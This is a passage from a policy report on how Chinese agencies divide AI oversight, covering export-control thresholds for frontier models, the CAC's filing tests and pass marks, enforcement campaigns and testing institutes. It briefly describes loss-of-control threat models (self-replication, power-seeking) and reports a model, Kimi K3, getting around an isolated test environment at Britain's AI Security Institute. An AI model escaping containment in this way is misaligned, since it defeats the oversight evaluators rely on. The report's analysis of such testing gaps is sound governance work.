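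MOST's political standing rose in 2023, but it gave up peripheral duties and has since been less involved in domestic AI regulation. Sheehan considers its new position unsettled. Staffing a party commission lets a ministry advise on the whole direction of a technology, but gives it less reason to run its own licensing or inspection system.

### AI+ and the ethics reviews

In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed close to the best American systems. China's leaders regained confidence in the country's AI, but the economy was still weak, and venture capital funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the first quarter. The two conditions in Carnegie's account, confidence in Chinese AI and the strength of the economy, now pointed in opposite directions. Carnegie named a key agency for each earlier period but wrote "TBD" for this one.

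In March of that year, regulators extended the CAC's existing work by adopting rules that require providers to label AI-generated content. The NDRC also received the AI+ initiative that year. Carnegie's researchers described the initiative at the time as closer to a rallying cry than a plan, because it did not yet divide responsibilities among ministries.

The 2017 and 2025 plans show the shift most clearly, because the State Council issued both and a different agency led the work each time. The 2017 plan was largely about developing AI, while the 2025 plan, AI+, is about spreading it through the economy. The leadership may therefore have picked a different agency to suit a new priority, rather than because it thought MOST had done badly.

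The handover is clearer in ethics review, where a committee examines research for ethical problems, ideally before the work goes ahead. MOST had pushed for mandatory reviews, but MIIT led work on the final regulation of 2025.

The 2023 reorganisation offers a simpler explanation for the handover than MIIT winning a contest with MOST. MOST had become a strategic office with less interest in daily regulation, while MIIT had institutes and standards bodies that could support the reviews. No public account shows MOST resisting the change. Although the handover is good evidence that responsibility moved, it does little to show that the two ministries fought over it.

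MIIT also shares the subject of ethics with other bodies. Guangming Online's *The "Smarter" AI Gets, the More Cybersecurity Must Stay "Online"* (2026), a commentary on national cybersecurity week, lists new guidelines on the ethics and safety of AI applications among the year's cybersecurity achievements. Version 3.0 of the AI Safety and Governance Framework was released at the same event. Bodies with more power to make companies comply now use the ethics vocabulary that MOST used early on.

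### State Security calls for a risk control system

Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response in a speech at the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026, and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua. Most of these ideas were already being discussed in 2025, but a speech by Xi gives any ministry a reason to propose its own way of carrying them out.

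Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published his proposals two months later, on 13 September, in *Zhongguo Wangxin*, a CAC magazine. The article's title translates as "Build a Comprehensive AI Security Barrier and Promote the Healthy and Orderly Development of AI". Lianhe Zaobao's *China's State Security Minister Chen Yixin Names Six Major AI Risks* (2026) gives the date and the title. The text by an official surnamed Chen that the CAC posted on WeChat that month was almost certainly this article.

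Chen named six areas of risk:

- political security, including rumours and deepfakes spread by hostile forces
- cyberattacks
- espionage and leaks of sensitive data
- foreign restrictions on technology
- strain on law and public order
- changes in warfare

Chen named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a new stage in cyberattacks, in which software can find weaknesses in bulk and link them into complete attacks, according to the extracts in JRJ's *China's Minister of State Security* (2026). This overlaps with frontier risk, but he presented it mainly as a threat from foreign states and organisations. He said much less about the possibility that a Chinese developer could lose control of its own model.

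United Daily News' *Mainland State Security Minister Warns of Six AI Threats* (2026) reports that Chen put the Party's overall leadership, including its control of the internet and data, at the top of his list of remedies. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), he also asked for closer coordination among departments, stronger security reviews, a supervision platform to monitor risks and issue early warnings, and laws covering AI research, development, use and oversight.

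The article looks more like support for the CAC, or a request to be included in its work, than an attempt by State Security to replace the CAC and run AI oversight itself. Chen wrote for the CAC's own magazine, the day before cybersecurity week opened, and endorsed the party control of the internet on which the CAC's authority rests. Chen names no agency to run the monitoring platform in the published passages. State Security might still want that role, because espionage and foreign cyberattacks are in its field and the platform could give it information about models and companies.

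The timing suggests the minister's article was also meant for a foreign audience. World Journal's *Warning from China's State Security Minister* (2026), which relays New York Times reporting, quotes the law professor Henry Gao. He saw the article as a warning before Xi's summit with Trump on 24 September that China would not trade political security or control over its data for an international safety agreement. His reading is compatible with the bureaucratic one.

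### The export control draft

MOFCOM and MOST made the most precise new claim on 16 October 2026, when they proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Of these, 23 concern AI. The ministries would ban the export of six and require licences for the other 17, according to *Revision of the Technology Export Catalogue* (2026), an analysis of the draft's wording by the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

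For large models, the draft would require a licence to export "core technology" if the model met any one of three tests:

- Developers used at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of computing, to train it.
- It has at least two trillion parameters, the numerical values that a model learns in training.
- It ranks in the global top ten for overall performance or on another measure, such as volume of use, training efficiency or safety performance.

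Core technology includes the model's weights (its trained parameters), source code and architecture, and methods for training or running it more efficiently. Separate controls apply to agents and to models trained on sensitive data. The draft would ban exports of some AI systems that write malicious code. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, says the abilities covered by the cybersecurity ban include escaping isolated test environments and self-replication. Researchers who study loss of control over AI worry about the same abilities.

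The thresholds would affect few models at first. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the draft's threshold. Only four Chinese models released since mid-2024 had more than two trillion parameters. The ranking test is broader but harder to apply, because the draft names no ranking body and leaderboards often rank models differently.

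The public consultation closed on 15 November. On 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the new controls as a proposal. However, one part has been binding since 16 October. Exporters of the listed technologies must register transfers with MOFCOM before making them, including transfers already under way, until the revised catalogue takes effect.

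These rules would not amount to a safety review, because they do not require anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities before export. A company could offer a model with two trillion parameters to the Chinese public without triggering them. Foreign customers could still use Chinese models through apps or online interfaces without a licence, and technology already in the public domain would be exempt.

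Even so, the draft could matter for releases inside China. Many leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, and the draft treats open-sourcing restricted technology as an export that needs a licence. MOFCOM says these licences would be automatic and that companies could export as soon as they reported. Colville thinks the ministries mainly want to monitor open-sourcing, but he warns that they could later use the licences to delay or block a release. Until now the CAC has had the clearest power to keep a model off the market, and the draft would give two other ministries some power over models with published weights.

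The joint signature follows existing practice, since MOFCOM and MOST also issued the 2023 version of the catalogue together and revised it in July 2025 through Announcement No. 28. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) traces the catalogue's legal basis to the Foreign Trade Law and the regulations on technology imports and exports. MOST therefore co-signed the thresholds for frontier models partly because of trade law, and its signature is weak evidence of whether it is recovering its old lead on AI.

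The draft does show how an agency can extend an old power to a new case. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese agent start-up that had moved to Singapore. MOFCOM reviewed the deal, and an NDRC-led security review then resulted in its reversal. ChinaTalk explains that a similar sale could need an export licence under the new catalogue, so the government would no longer have to rely on its powers over investment. MOFCOM would gain influence over a type of case in which the NDRC had the decisive role. There is no evidence that the NDRC objected.

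Officials and observers give other reasons for the draft. A MOFCOM spokesperson told reporters that it would help prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The state-run Global Times defended it as a routine revision aimed at no particular country, in *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026). In The National's *China targets AI technology exports with new controls* (2026), the trade specialist Wendy Cutler describes it as a tool for controlling strategic exports during a fragile truce with Washington.

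Trade policy is probably the main reason, because the draft also covers solar panels and biomedicine, which have nothing to do with AI safety. The thresholds for models still matter because they give Chinese officials a working definition of a frontier model that another agency could use in domestic rules.

### What signatures can show

The documents support a clearer history than the agencies' own statements do, as long as readers do not expect too much of them.

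| Date | Document | Bodies, in order where jointly issued |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | National AI development plan | State Council; MOST led implementation |
| December 2021 | Rules on recommendation algorithms | CAC, MIIT, MPS, market regulator |
| November 2022 | Rules on deep synthesis | CAC, MIIT, MPS |
| April 2023 | Draft measures on generative AI | CAC alone |
| July 2023 | Final measures on generative AI | CAC, NDRC, Education, MOST, MIIT, MPS, broadcasting regulator |
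| 2025 | AI+ plan | State Council; NDRC leads implementation |
| 2025 | Regulation on ethics reviews | MIIT led |
| October 2026 | Draft export control catalogue | MOFCOM, MOST |

Carnegie's researchers treat the order of signatures as one measure of influence and stress that the NDRC came second in July 2023. First place is informative, but the later places are less so. The Ministry of Education came third, ahead of MOST, MIIT and the police, although it has never been a leading regulator of AI. The order after the CAC also matches the State Council's usual list of its departments, in which the NDRC comes before the others.

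The NDRC's second place could therefore be a matter of protocol. The fact that it signed at all is better evidence, since it had signed neither of the two earlier regulations. The order also varies by subject. When MIIT led the network plan of November 2026, the CAC came second and the NDRC third. Signatures show which agencies were formally responsible for a text and which agreed to it, but not which agencies persuaded the others.

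### Why an agency would want the lead

Money and staff are the most obvious motive. Carnegie's researchers write that an agency's place in the signature order and its role in implementation affect its budget and its officials' careers. This fits Lieberthal's account of Chinese bureaucracies bargaining over resources. But the Carnegie researchers give no budget or staffing figures, and nobody has published evidence that the CAC or the NDRC received more of either because it led on AI. Status and workload can also move in opposite directions, as when MOST rose in standing but gave up duties in the 2023 reorganisation.

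There is better evidence that agencies want a role in a growing field. Several have extended powers they already had. The CAC adapted its algorithm registry for chatbots, MOFCOM is adapting a catalogue that dates from 2001, and the NDRC went from building data centres to leading AI+. Chen wrote that more than 500 million people in China were using AI products by June 2026. An agency that stays out of a field that large may lose part of its existing work to others, as the CAC lost some of its authority over data to the new National Data Administration.

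Officials can also disagree because their agencies exist for different purposes, even when nobody stands to gain from the disagreement. An official who polices online speech will see a chatbot as a possible source of forbidden content, while an economic planner will see a way to raise productivity. Public texts fit this explanation well. The CAC's April 2023 draft would have required truthful output, the NDRC's reviews cover business confidence, and the minister of state security put political security first among the risks he listed. But an agency seeking a larger budget would describe AI in the same terms.

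The motives of senior leaders are harder to see. When authority moves between agencies, it can move between the leaders who oversee them. Ethics review, for example, went from a ministry linked to Ding Xuexiang to one that Zhang Guoqing oversees, and the NDRC's rise may have helped both Ding and He Lifeng. No public evidence shows that any of them asked for these changes. The 2027 Party congress could strengthen such interests, because leaders may want achievements to show before it and may hold different portfolios afterwards.

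Fear of blame, by contrast, would discourage agencies from taking responsibility for AI safety decisions. An agency that cleared a model would face questions if someone used it in a serious attack, and an agency that blocked one might have to answer for holding back Chinese companies. This could explain why several agencies want influence over AI but none has taken on the duty to test frontier models for severe risks and stop dangerous ones. Issuing rules jointly would also reduce each agency's exposure to blame by spreading responsibility among the signatories. This explanation is still a hypothesis, because a lack of expertise or of a legal mandate would produce the same gap, and no published testimony describes a Chinese agency refusing the task because it feared blame.

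Agencies may also compete for AI because it brings foreign attention, through summits and contact with other governments. China sent a vice-minister from MOST to the British AI safety summit in 2023 and Zhang Guoqing to the Paris summit in 2025. Sheehan links the change partly to the summits' different emphases and to the earlier invitation from Paris, so it does not show that MOST lost a contest. People also told Sheehan that agencies competed in 2024 to own a Chinese safety institute that might win China a place in an international network. This is the most direct testimony of competition over AI, although it is second-hand and does not identify any agency's motive.

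### Competition, division of labour or deliberate balance

Agencies with overlapping roles may not be competing. Senior leaders might have divided the work on purpose, giving science to MOST, online services to the CAC, coordination to the NDRC and industrial uses to MIIT. They might instead keep several agencies involved so that no single agency, and no leader above it, controls AI. Asia Society's view that Xi has balanced the senior portfolios supports the second explanation.

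The three explanations predict different things, although outsiders can see only some of them:

| Evidence | If agencies compete | If leaders divided the work | If leaders keep a balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandates | Agencies act first and seek authority later | Clear instructions come before action | Leaders give overlapping instructions on purpose |
| Budgets and posts | Agencies press for more when they gain the lead | Resources follow the workload | Leaders compensate agencies that lose ground |
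| Disputes | Ministries object to one another's drafts and appeal upwards | Disputes are few and mostly technical | Leaders refuse a single lead even when ministries agree on one |
| Changes of senior leaders | Agencies with new patrons press new claims | Responsibilities stay much the same | Leaders move responsibilities to restore the balance |

A planned division of responsibilities between agencies would explain some of these events. MOST withdrew from regulation after a reorganisation with a stated purpose, MIIT was a sensible choice for ethics reviews, and the July 2023 measures required each ministry to manage generative AI within its own field. But if leaders had settled the division in advance, it is odd that the CAC's April 2023 draft needed such large changes by July, and that nobody announced the NDRC's coordinating role to the companies and officials it would affect.

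Leaders may have strengthened the NDRC just after the CAC had become dominant, and kept the CAC in the lead on rules, to balance the two agencies against each other. But almost any division of authority looks like deliberate balance in hindsight, and leaders had let the CAC dominate for more than two years. Supporting this explanation would require a record of leaders rejecting a single lead agency because it would be too powerful, and no such record is public.

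Sheehan writes that leaders gave the NDRC the coordinating role after ChatGPT's debut, but gives no exact date. If they did so before 11 April 2023, the CAC issued its strict draft alone even though a coordinator existed, which would suggest rivalry or at least poor coordination. If they did so between then and July, they were probably stepping in to correct the CAC.

The most plausible current account is that top leaders decide how much to prioritize control or growth, and agencies compete over the details within those limits. This fits the large changes around the crackdown and ChatGPT, when the leadership's priorities changed first. It also fits the compromises in the July 2023 measures and the reported contest over a safety institute. Lim reached a similar conclusion about military-civil fusion. But some analysts describe the competition more confidently than the evidence supports, since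 that evidence comes mostly from the timing of documents and a few private conversations.

Two coming events should provide better evidence. The final export catalogue may show whether the CAC or the NDRC gained a formal role in licensing frontier models, although trade law makes MOFCOM and MOST the usual signatories regardless of what the agencies negotiated in private. After the 2027 congress, outsiders will be able to see whether the same ministries remain responsible for AI when the leaders above them change.

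## Mandatory testing and filing under the Cyberspace Administration

Under Article 17 of the 2023 measures on generative AI, a company must test its own chatbot, submit the results to the CAC and wait for clearance before offering it to the Chinese public. No other known Chinese procedure requires both a test and an official decision before a model's public release. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), a provider must show that its model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination, respects fair competition and individual rights, and is adequately transparent and reliable.

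### Which services must file

Article 17 covers public services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which almost certainly includes general chatbots. The CAC also seems to interpret the duty broadly. HK01's *Cyberspace Regulator Launches Four-Month Campaign* reports that when the CAC announced a campaign against AI abuses in April 2026, it stressed that all generative AI services must complete filing or registration as the rules require.

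Filing and registration are separate procedures. A company that offers its own model files with the national CAC. If an app directly calls a model that has already completed filing, for example through an API (a connection that lets one program use another), the app's provider registers with the local cyberspace office instead. This presumably saves the national office from examining the same model again for every app built on it.

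Some companies must also file with the older algorithm registry. According to a survey of AI rules by the law firm Han Kun, the deep-synthesis regulation, which covers generated text as well as images and voices, requires algorithm filings from both service providers and the firms that supply their technology. A chatbot developer may therefore have to file with the CAC twice, under two regulations.

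The procedure also applies to models that run on a phone instead of a company's servers. In July 2026 the CAC announced that seven such services had completed filing. Yesky's *Seven On-Device Generative AI Services Complete Filing* lists Apple Intelligence, Samsung's Galaxy AI, and services from Huawei, Xiaomi and other Chinese brands.

### The self-assessment

Providers test their own models against a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, prepared by TC260. The market regulator and the national standards administration issued it in April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November that year. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The standard developed from a February 2024 technical document, which AGORA holds as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*.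 It keeps that document's division into training data, model safety and safety measures.

This standard is formally only recommended, so it is not binding in itself. But according to its introduction, it is meant to support filing, registration and testing, and a company with poor results would probably struggle to get clearance. CSET's editors doubt that regulators can enforce the stricter parts, such as those on personal data and copyright, while Chinese developers are competing fiercely and releasing new models so quickly.

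Companies subject to the standard helped to write it, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei Cloud. The other drafters include CNCERT, several universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Involving the companies gave TC260 access to people who build large models, but it also gave the companies a say in how hard the tests would be.

The assessment begins with the training data. Before collecting data from a source, the provider must check a random sample and reject the source if more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". It checks another sample after collection and filters all the data before training.

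The provider then writes a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. The standard sets a minimum number of questions for each risk, which gives these totals for the five groups:

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, harmful falsehoods | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, occupation | 450 |
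| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright, trade secrets, unfair competition | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Privacy, reputation, physical or mental health | 140 |
| Failures in sensitive services, such as medicine | 2 | Gross inaccuracy, useless answers | 40 |

The minimums require 1,130 questions, including 850 for the first two groups. Providers can choose how to distribute the other 870 or more questions in the bank among the risks. They must update the bank at least once a month.

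Two smaller banks, each of at least 500 questions, test when the model refuses to answer. One contains questions it should refuse, and the other contains questions it should answer, on subjects including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs. Without the second bank, a company could pass by training its model to avoid every politically sensitive subject.

The standard sets these sample sizes and pass marks:

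| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type | 98% acceptable |
| Model answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Model answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
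| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

The 90 per cent mark applies to the model's output before any other system has processed it, so a provider cannot meet it just by filtering what users see. Filters are still necessary for other parts of the standard, which requires a library of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, updated weekly.

Some requirements concern the security of the system rather than its answers. Developers must regularly check models for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour, and audit the software they use to build them. They must also separate the training environment from the one that serves the public, either by using different machines or through software barriers such as separate virtual networks.

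### Official review and the number of services

A provider applies through its local cyberspace office, which can help it prepare, and the national CAC completes the filing. Beijing's office offers individual guidance and has cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Beijing matters more than most cities because it has so many developers. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) put its share of filed models at 30 per cent in January.

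Officials and outside evaluators can use the same standard as the companies. Less is publicly known about how officials decide, including how often they repeat a company's tests or put their own questions to a model. The CAC's regular announcements list approvals, but not test scores or the number of failed applications.

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing and 955 apps or functions had completed local registration, including 133 filings and 224 registrations from September and October, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 filings and 435 registrations at the end of 2025. The CAC therefore approved 497 services in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 in all of 2025.

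ABC Color's *China Raises Registered Generative AI Services to 1,245* (2026) cautions that these figures count services, not models or companies. They are an even poorer guide to how many frontier models the CAC has examined, since a phone assistant and a leading laboratory's main chatbot each count as one service.

### Duties after launch

Once a service is public, its provider must prominently display the name of the model it uses and the filing or registration number. Since September 2025, it must also label AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's metadata. The standard also calls for staff to monitor the service, a channel for complaints, and suspension of users who repeatedly enter illegal requests. After an important update, the provider should carry out its own safety assessment again, but the standard itself does not require a new filing.

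CAC rules issued in September 2025 require most network operators to tell the provincial cyberspace office within four hours of discovering a cybersecurity incident rated "relatively major" or worse. Mondaq's *China's Key Developments in Artificial Intelligence Governance in 2025* also describes a TC260 emergency guide, published the same month, that adapts incident reporting to generative AI and sets four levels of severity. Providers should report immediately if, for example, a serious breach of socialist values or a large data leak affects more than 10,000 users, or if such incidents happen five times within 24 hours.

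The guide also covers AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models, so it is broader than the pre-launch tests. But it is a practice guide and has less force than the four-hour rule. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Reuters that AI incidents in China may go unreported, as VOA noted in October 2026.

### The 2026 enforcement campaign

The CAC enforces these duties partly through campaigns. It announced the latest on 30 April 2026 and planned to run it for four months in two phases. The first phase mainly covered how companies build and run AI services. Its seven targets included unfiled models, weak filtering, unsafe training data, missing labels and poor safety management of open-source models. The second phase mainly covered what people publish with AI.

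According to the CAC's statement of 6 July 2026, which Xinhua republished, authorities dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products that broke the rules in the first phase. They also removed over 6 million pieces of illegal content, acted against 26,000 accounts, and took down more than 1,300 AI-related goods and nine open-source datasets.

Provincial offices did much of this work, using different methods. The Guangdong office used technical inspections, site visits and formal summonses. The Zhejiang office told companies to improve how their models judge meaning and to repeat tests frequently, so that corrections would not introduce new faults. Huawei added filing and labelling checks to its app store. These checks probably extend the CAC's reach considerably, because Huawei can block an unfiled app before officials find it.

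The CAC's statement does not break down the 14,000 products by offence, so the total cannot be read as a count of unfiled models. Many may have been small apps or agents. The CAC also does not name any leading model that it withdrew. It says that MiniMax, a large developer, identified and blocked attempts to use AI to write viruses and phishing software. This is the example closest to frontier risk, but the CAC presents it as the company's own work and gives no test result.

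The second phase mostly targeted content, though HK01 also lists rule-breaking apps, such as ones that digitally undress people or tell fortunes with AI. United Daily News' *Cyberspace Regulator Tackles AI Abuses Again* reports that by 2 September the CAC had removed another 5.61 million items and acted against 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. Its examples included distorted versions of *Journey to the West*, fake disaster scenes and impersonations of public figures.

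A 2025 campaign had the same two phases and also began with unfiled models. Mondaq's review of that year found that most local penalties concerned content management or failure to file. The repeated focus on filing suggests that the CAC takes the duty seriously and that many smaller providers still ignore it.

### How the agenda widened

While the CAC was enforcing content rules, bodies under its guidance were writing about much graver dangers. TC260 released the first version of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024. The framework divided risks into those inherent in the technology, those from its use, and indirect effects on society. Besides biased data and deepfakes, it mentioned the risk of AI helping people develop nuclear or biochemical weapons.

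It also described a loss of control in which future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) identifies this as the first explicit loss-of-control scenario in a Chinese AI safety framework. The CAC was therefore concerned with the subject before DeepSeek's success in early 2025 and Xi's 2026 speech on human control.

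CNCERT organised the work on version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, published on 15 September 2025. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares the first version to a declaration and the second to an instruction manual. Version 2.0 has more than 30 measures for different stages of a model's life. For example, developers should build in the ability to return to an earlier version of the model during research and development, and third-party tools should be checked for vulnerabilities during deployment. The framework also proposes "kill switches" to shut systems down.

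The new version raised the possibility that AI could suddenly become much more intelligent and then escape control, and it added preventing loss of control to the governance principles. An expert commentary later published on the CAC's website linked this principle to threats to human survival.

The risk grades in version 2.0 of the Framework depend on a system's use, its scale and its level of intelligence. The last criterion is the most relevant to frontier models, because a regulator could use it to impose heavier duties on a highly capable system even if the system produced no forbidden content. But the Framework is non-binding guidance, and the grades do not determine whether a service can complete its filing.

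Version 3.0 followed in September 2026. A third edition in three years shows that the CAC and its technical bodies regularly review the subject. Revising the Framework does not by itself change its legal status, and the main question for oversight is whether addressing any of its frontier risks will become a condition of filing.

TC260's working group on AI safety and security, WG9, could help with that change through the standards it is drawing up from the Framework. A standard could specify, for instance, how to test whether a model gives real help with a biological weapon and what result would be too dangerous. The CAC would still have to add the test to the filing procedure, and if that meant changing the 2023 measures, it might need the other signatories to agree.

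Bodies above the CAC are also pressing for such standards. The national emergency plan of February 2025 listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In October 2026 the Party leadership and the State Council issued guidelines that again called for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. VOA reports that the guidelines set a direction and leave agencies to work out standards, enforcement and companies' duties. They do not specify which agency would run the monitoring system.

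### Human-like services and agents

Geopolitechs observed in 2025 that the CAC had not hurried to issue new binding rules after those on generative AI, and was using TC260's documents to maintain its influence. That changed somewhat on 10 April 2026, when the CAC and four other departments issued interim measures on human-like interactive services, which simulate how a person communicates. The measures took effect in July, according to the law firm Merits & Tree.

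The measures make providers responsible for safety from deployment through operation and upgrades to the end of the service. They also prohibit giving users' interaction data to third parties, according to GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026). One of the 133 services that completed filing in September and October was of this new type, so the CAC is using its existing filing procedure for it.

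In May the CAC and other bodies issued joint guidelines on agents. Developers are to improve their ability to detect, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour by an agent. Users should keep the final say over decisions that an agent makes autonomously. The guidelines list risks including data poisoning, manipulated algorithms, software vulnerabilities and "operational loss of control".

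The last phrase is probably narrower than the scenario in the Framework. An agent could lose control operationally by deleting the wrong files or making an unapproved payment, without seeking power. Still, the ability to notice and stop such behaviour would be useful against more serious failures. Unlike the question banks, the guidelines directly address the actions of AI systems, but they set no pass mark that an agent has to reach before release.

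### Which frontier risks the filing tests

None of the standard's 31 risks is help with weapons of mass destruction, help with cyberattacks or loss of human control. The gap between the filing tests and the CAC's other documents looks like this:

| Risk | Test for filing | Other documents |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden political content | At least 50 questions on each of eight risks | TC260 emergency guide |
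| Backdoors and software flaws in the system | Inspections and security audits | TC260 emergency guide |
| Help with cyberattacks | No category of its own | Framework; TC260 emergency guide |
| Help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons | No category of its own | Framework |
| Loss of human control | None | Framework; guidelines on agents |

The table may slightly understate what companies test. The standard includes broad categories such as endangering national security, promoting terrorism, endangering someone's health, and anything else the law prohibits. A provider could put questions about poisons or malicious software under one of these. Models must also refuse obviously extreme requests. Some of the training that makes a model refuse illegal content probably also makes it less willing to help with an attack.

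A model that refuses a request may still be able to carry it out. The filing tests measure how a model responds to ordinary questions. A test for dangerous capabilities has to measure what the model could do for a determined user, including one who disguises the request or removes the model's safeguards. This may require specialists in biology or computer security, long practical tasks, and a comparison with what the user could achieve without AI.

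The pass marks are also unsuitable for severe risks. If a company draws 1,000 questions at random from a bank of 2,000, and 50 questions in the bank cover a particular risk, about 25 of those will appear in the test. The model could answer all 25 unacceptably and lose only 2.5 percentage points overall. A regulator may tolerate that for a form of discrimination, but hardly for instructions that could help someone start an epidemic.

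Loss of control is even harder to detect with a question bank, because it depends on what a system does when it has tools and some freedom to act. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around an isolated test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. No question bank, however large, would have revealed that behaviour.

Zhang, Kodama and colleagues agree that China's rules mainly address content and security harms, and they see the filing procedure as something to build on. They recommend that regulators require evaluations for catastrophic risks and make frontier developers adopt safety policies. These would commit each company in advance to particular safeguards if its model crossed a threshold of dangerous ability.

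They also cite the standard's numerical limits as evidence that Chinese regulators are willing to regulate by capability. This somewhat overstates the case, because the existing limits cap how often a model may produce bad answers, and a more capable model can meet them more easily. The limits do show that the CAC can make market entry depend on a measurable test, which would otherwise be the hardest part of the proposal to create.

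Outsiders cannot easily check whether companies do more in private. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 Chinese model releases between 2021 and September 2026 and found published model-specific safety results for only 3.6 per cent, according to VOA. That figure measures disclosure, so it does not show how many companies tested for frontier risks without publishing the results. Filing does little to improve disclosure, since the CAC does not publish test scores.

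### Internal models and open weights

The 2023 measures exempt research and internal business use, so a laboratory does not need permission for every experiment. But a developer could also use its most capable model internally for months, for example to write software or assist with research, without a mandatory test. If such a model escaped control during training or internal use, the CAC might have no legal involvement with it until it received an incident report.

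A developer that only posts model weights for others to download does not clearly fit the standard's definition of a provider, which is an organisation or individual that offers a generative AI service through means such as an interactive or programmable interface. If the developer also runs a chatbot in China, it must file that service, and another company that uses the weights to build a public service must file its own. These filings cover only the services and have no effect on someone who runs a private copy or on a foreign company that never offers the model in China.

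Anyone with a model's weights can retrain it and weaken its refusals. The Framework acknowledges that open-source models can be misused, and The Straits Times reports that Chinese standards envisage outside researchers testing and auditing them. Neither the Framework nor the standards require developers to test a model for severe risks before publishing it. The draft export controls of October 2026 would require a licence for some releases but not a safety test.

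The CAC claims some authority over open-source AI, since it made poor safety management of such models a target of the 2026 campaign. In its July statement, it reported the removal of nine datasets but no action against a model with published weights.

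## Testing by ministry institutes, state laboratories and industry

Several Chinese institutes test for capabilities that the CAC's filing procedure leaves out, such as whether a model can carry out a cyberattack or copy itself. None can make a company submit a model, delay a release or fix a fault. Shanghai AI Laboratory, which publishes some of the most detailed results, mostly has to test models that companies have already released.

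### Who supervises the testers

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), an MIIT institute, runs the Fangsheng platform, which tests AI output for gender bias, violent content and offences against "public order and morality". IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese bodies doing similar work to the British and American safety institutes, also found some interest in more extreme risks. One benchmark on the platform apparently checks whether a model appeals for rights, and a CAICT report on Fangsheng cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's concern that AI could take over from humanity.

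CAICT came closer to testing for frontier risk in November 2025, when it published an evaluation of 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. According to Zhang and colleagues, it rated two of them high-risk. One concern was how often people without professional skills could get a model to produce complete attack code. AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the social enterprise Concordia AI, describes what is almost certainly the same evaluation and reports that most of the models lacked sufficient safeguards against such misuse. Both accounts can be true if CAICT reserved its highest rating for the worst cases. The newsletter also reports that CAICT gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it thought this unlikely in the near term.

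Shanghai AI Laboratory is a government-backed non-profit research institution. Its main purpose is to support the Chinese AI industry and make technical breakthroughs, so it shares some of MIIT's conflict of interest. It runs OpenCompass, a widely used platform for evaluating models, and built SALAD-Bench, which covers toxic content, manipulation, and help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

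The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance was founded in February 2025. Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, heads the institute, which Asia Society places under the academy. In February 2026 its researchers published a benchmark for frontier risks, *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Of the paper's 21 authors, 18 also list a laboratory at the academy's Institute of Automation as an affiliation, which suggests that the new institute shares most of its researchers with the older one.

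The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) also has government backing and develops its own advanced models. It has done some technical work on extreme risks, but IAPS judged that it contributed to safety mainly by bringing Chinese and foreign scientists together, through its annual conference and the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In 2025 the United States put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed organisations.

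These institutes' backers are easier to identify than their spending on safety. A "government-backed" institute could have a dedicated budget for testing or just a few safety researchers in an organisation that mostly builds models.

### Red lines, yellow lines and zones

In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary procedure for companies that develop general-purpose models. It covers misuse, accidents, loss of control and the systemic risks that arise from how AI interacts with the rest of society.

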